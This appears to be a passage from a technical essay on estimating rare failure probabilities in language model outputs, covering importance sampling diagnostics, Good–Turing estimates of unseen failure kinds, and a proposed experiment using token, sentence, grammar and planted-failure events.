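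Theory also predicts underestimates when the sample is too small. Beh and colleagues restate a bound by Chatterjee and Diaconis for this case. Suppose the proposal underrepresents every failure by about the same factor, and the sample is 100 times smaller than the exponential rule requires. The estimate then has at most a 10% chance of reaching even half the true value.

A test therefore needs many repeated runs and a measure that penalizes underestimates. The usual measure, relative squared error, penalizes them too little. An estimate of zero has an error of 1, while one that is 100 times too high has an error of 9,801. The proposal above would score about 1 in nearly every test, no worse than an estimator that always returns zero. Yang and colleagues instead use the quantile log error, which is the number of powers of ten within which 95% of runs match the true probability. The proposal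 above would score 3, and an estimator that returns zero in more than 5% of runs would score infinity.

### What the diagnostics can detect

The most common diagnostic for importance sampling is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each sample. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes it as a classic measure that runs from 1, when one sample has all the weight, to the full sample size, when all weights are equal. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a low value is a warning that the sample may need to be larger.

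A high effective sample size is not evidence that the sample is large enough. In the refund example, about 5,000 of the 10,000 samples are forbidden promises with identical weights, so the effective sample size among them is 5,000, the highest possible. If the calculation included every promise the proposal can make, in its true proportion, the effective share would be about two in a billion. Yang and colleagues make the same point and use the measure only to adjust how strongly they train a proposal. In Liu and colleagues' test, the version with random groups had the highest effective sample size, 4,085 compared with about 750 for the others. The 4,085 evidently includes harmless stories, since only 0.1% of the samples were toxic. The refund proposal would also pass Chatterjee and Diaconis's check on the largest weight, because each promise has only 1/5,000 of the total weight.

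Running several different proposals is more informative. A second proposal that favored the neglected wordings would give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, and the thousandfold disagreement would be hard to overlook. The higher estimate deserves more attention, because most errors are underestimates. With five proposals, dividing the highest estimate by 100 still gives a lower bound with 95% confidence.

The tester can also take the failures found with one proposal and calculate their weights under another. A failure with a weight of 999 under the other proposal is an example of what that proposal missed. This takes one forward pass through each model and no new samples.

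But all the proposals may miss the same wordings. Yang and colleagues train their proposals with a substitute score, and they warn that no later step can recover failures that the score systematically misses. If every proposal came from raising the probability of the word "refund", they would probably all miss "Your money is on its way" and still give similar estimates.

Good–Turing estimation, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, addresses the question of unseen categories directly. It estimates the total probability of all categories that haven't appeared yet as

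(number of categories seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

If 20 failures include 15 kinds of promise that appear once each, about 75% of the probability of failure belongs to kinds not yet seen. Someone first has to sort the failures into kinds, because nearly all long answers are unique as exact texts, and counting exact texts would always give an estimate near 100%.

The formula estimates the unseen share for whichever distribution the samples came from. In the refund example, every kind of promise among the 5,000 might appear many times, so the estimate would be zero. That is almost exactly right for the proposal, which produces the neglected wordings in only two of every billion promises, but those wordings make up 99.9% of the promises that the shop's model makes.

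The most revealing check uses failures that the original model produced. Any one of them has a 99.9% chance of being a wording that the proposal neglects, and its huge weight would expose the problem. The 13 toxic stories that Liu and colleagues found by ordinary sampling could be used this way. If a proposal covered all 13 well, we could be 95% confident that it covers at most 21% of toxic stories badly. This check can't be used for an event with probability 10⁻⁹, because nobody has such examples.

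### Events with many wordings and a known probability

A test can avoid this problem by using an event that many texts satisfy but whose probability can still be calculated. Yang and colleagues used the appearance of a given token anywhere in an answer of 10 to 50 tokens. To get a reference value, they sampled ordinary answers and added up the model's probability for that token at each step, stopping once it appeared. If that probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at each of 50 steps, the sum is 10⁻⁸. Every answer contributes to the estimate even if the token never appears, and the same answers can be used to calculate a reference value for every token in the vocabulary. The relative standard error was about 1% even for the rarest events.

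The methods under test based their estimates only on whether the token appeared in each sample, but Yang and colleagues also used the token's log-probability to train their proposal. For tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal needed 128 samples to get 95% of runs within a factor of about 15 of the true probability, on average. Yang and colleagues also tried Dorman and colleagues' tilting method with somewhat more computation. It was accurate for moderately rare tokens but never produced any token with a probability below about 10⁻⁵. Dorman and colleagues' own tail estimates had no such check.

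Researchers can vary the number of ways an event can occur by requiring several tokens, either in a fixed order or in any order. In ten-token answers from GPT-2, the words "the", "was" and "connect" appear in that order with probability 1.25 × 10⁻⁶, and in any order with probability 3.72 × 10⁻⁶. To get 95% of runs within a factor of ten, Yang and colleagues needed 1,152 samples for the fixed-order event and 4,096 for the any-order event, even though the any-order event is three times as common and so should be easier to estimate. The any-order version needed more samples for all five sets of words they tried. The two versions used different training scores, so the extra orderings may not be the only reason for the difference.

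Boyd, Showalter and colleagues estimate the probabilities of similar events in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2022). They sample only from the tokens that the event allows at each position, so every sample belongs to the event. To get a sample's weight, they add up the probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step and multiply these totals together. They also test a hybrid method that first finds probable members of the event with beam search, which keeps the most likely partial texts at each step. It adds up the exact probabilities of those members and estimates the rest by sampling. The hybrid was more precise on average in their experiments, though this isn't guaranteed.

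A grammar that generates many wordings comes closer to a meaning than a single wording does. The grammar with 54 refund promises needs only 54 forward passes for an exact total, provided the event specifies how to split each sentence into tokens. A grammar with twenty places and two choices at each generates about a million sentences, and scoring them all takes about 1/4,000 of the passes that Wu and Hilton used for each model and distribution. A researcher could therefore increase the number of wordings from one to a million and still know the exact probability. Sampling the sentences in proportion to their probabilities would also provide the genuine failures that the best diagnostic needs, however rare the event is.

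One could test an estimate for a judged meaning by using a very small language. With 20 allowed words and answers of exactly six words, there are 64 million possible answers. Judging them all would cost about $6,400 and give the exact probability of any verdict. But six words from such a short list leave little room for natural paraphrase.

Planting failures at a known rate lets an estimate be tested on longer answers. Suppose a system uses the shop's model, but once in a million answers it switches to a second model that makes a forbidden promise 90% of the time. The system redraws any answer from the first model that the judge flags, so all failures come from the second. The failure rate is then 9 × 10⁻⁷, and the probability of any complete answer is still easy to calculate. Fine-tuning a single network to fail once in a million answers would be more realistic, but nobody would know whether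 training had achieved exactly that rate.

### One experiment on four kinds of event

These events could go into one experiment that separates the effects of length, wording and judging. It would use one open-weight model and one prompt, with four events of roughly equal probability:

1. The answer begins with one particular token.
2. The answer is one particular sentence.
3. The answer is any sentence from a grammar, in versions with a hundred, ten thousand and a million sentences.
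4. The answer makes a forbidden promise according to a judge, with failures planted at a known rate.

The researchers would run each estimator 100 times per event with the same total budget, at probabilities near 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁷. At 10⁻⁴, brute force could confirm the planted rate. An estimator should use the same kind of guidance throughout, such as a judge's rating, because a token has a logit that can guide the estimator and a meaning does not. The grammar event would need one version with an exact membership check and another where a judge model reads the grammar's rules and decides. With 1,000 answers per run and a hundredth of a cent per verdict, judging would cost about $10 for each estimator and event.

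| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accurate for the token, poor for the sentence | The weights become unstable over a whole answer, even with one wording |
| Accurate for the sentence, worse as the grammar grows | The estimator misses wordings |
| Accurate with exact membership, poor with the judge | The judge's errors dominate |
| Accurate for the grammar, poor for the planted promises | Free paraphrase varies in ways that the grammar doesn't |
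| Poor for the sentence, accurate for the larger sets | The estimator finds kinds of text more easily than exact texts, so tests on strings understate its accuracy |
| Accurate for all four | Tests on strings are a fair guide for similar events at these rates |

If the estimates get worse as the grammar grows, the researchers could draw sentences from the grammar in their true proportions and calculate each sentence's weight. The sentences with the largest weights would show which wordings the estimator had missed.
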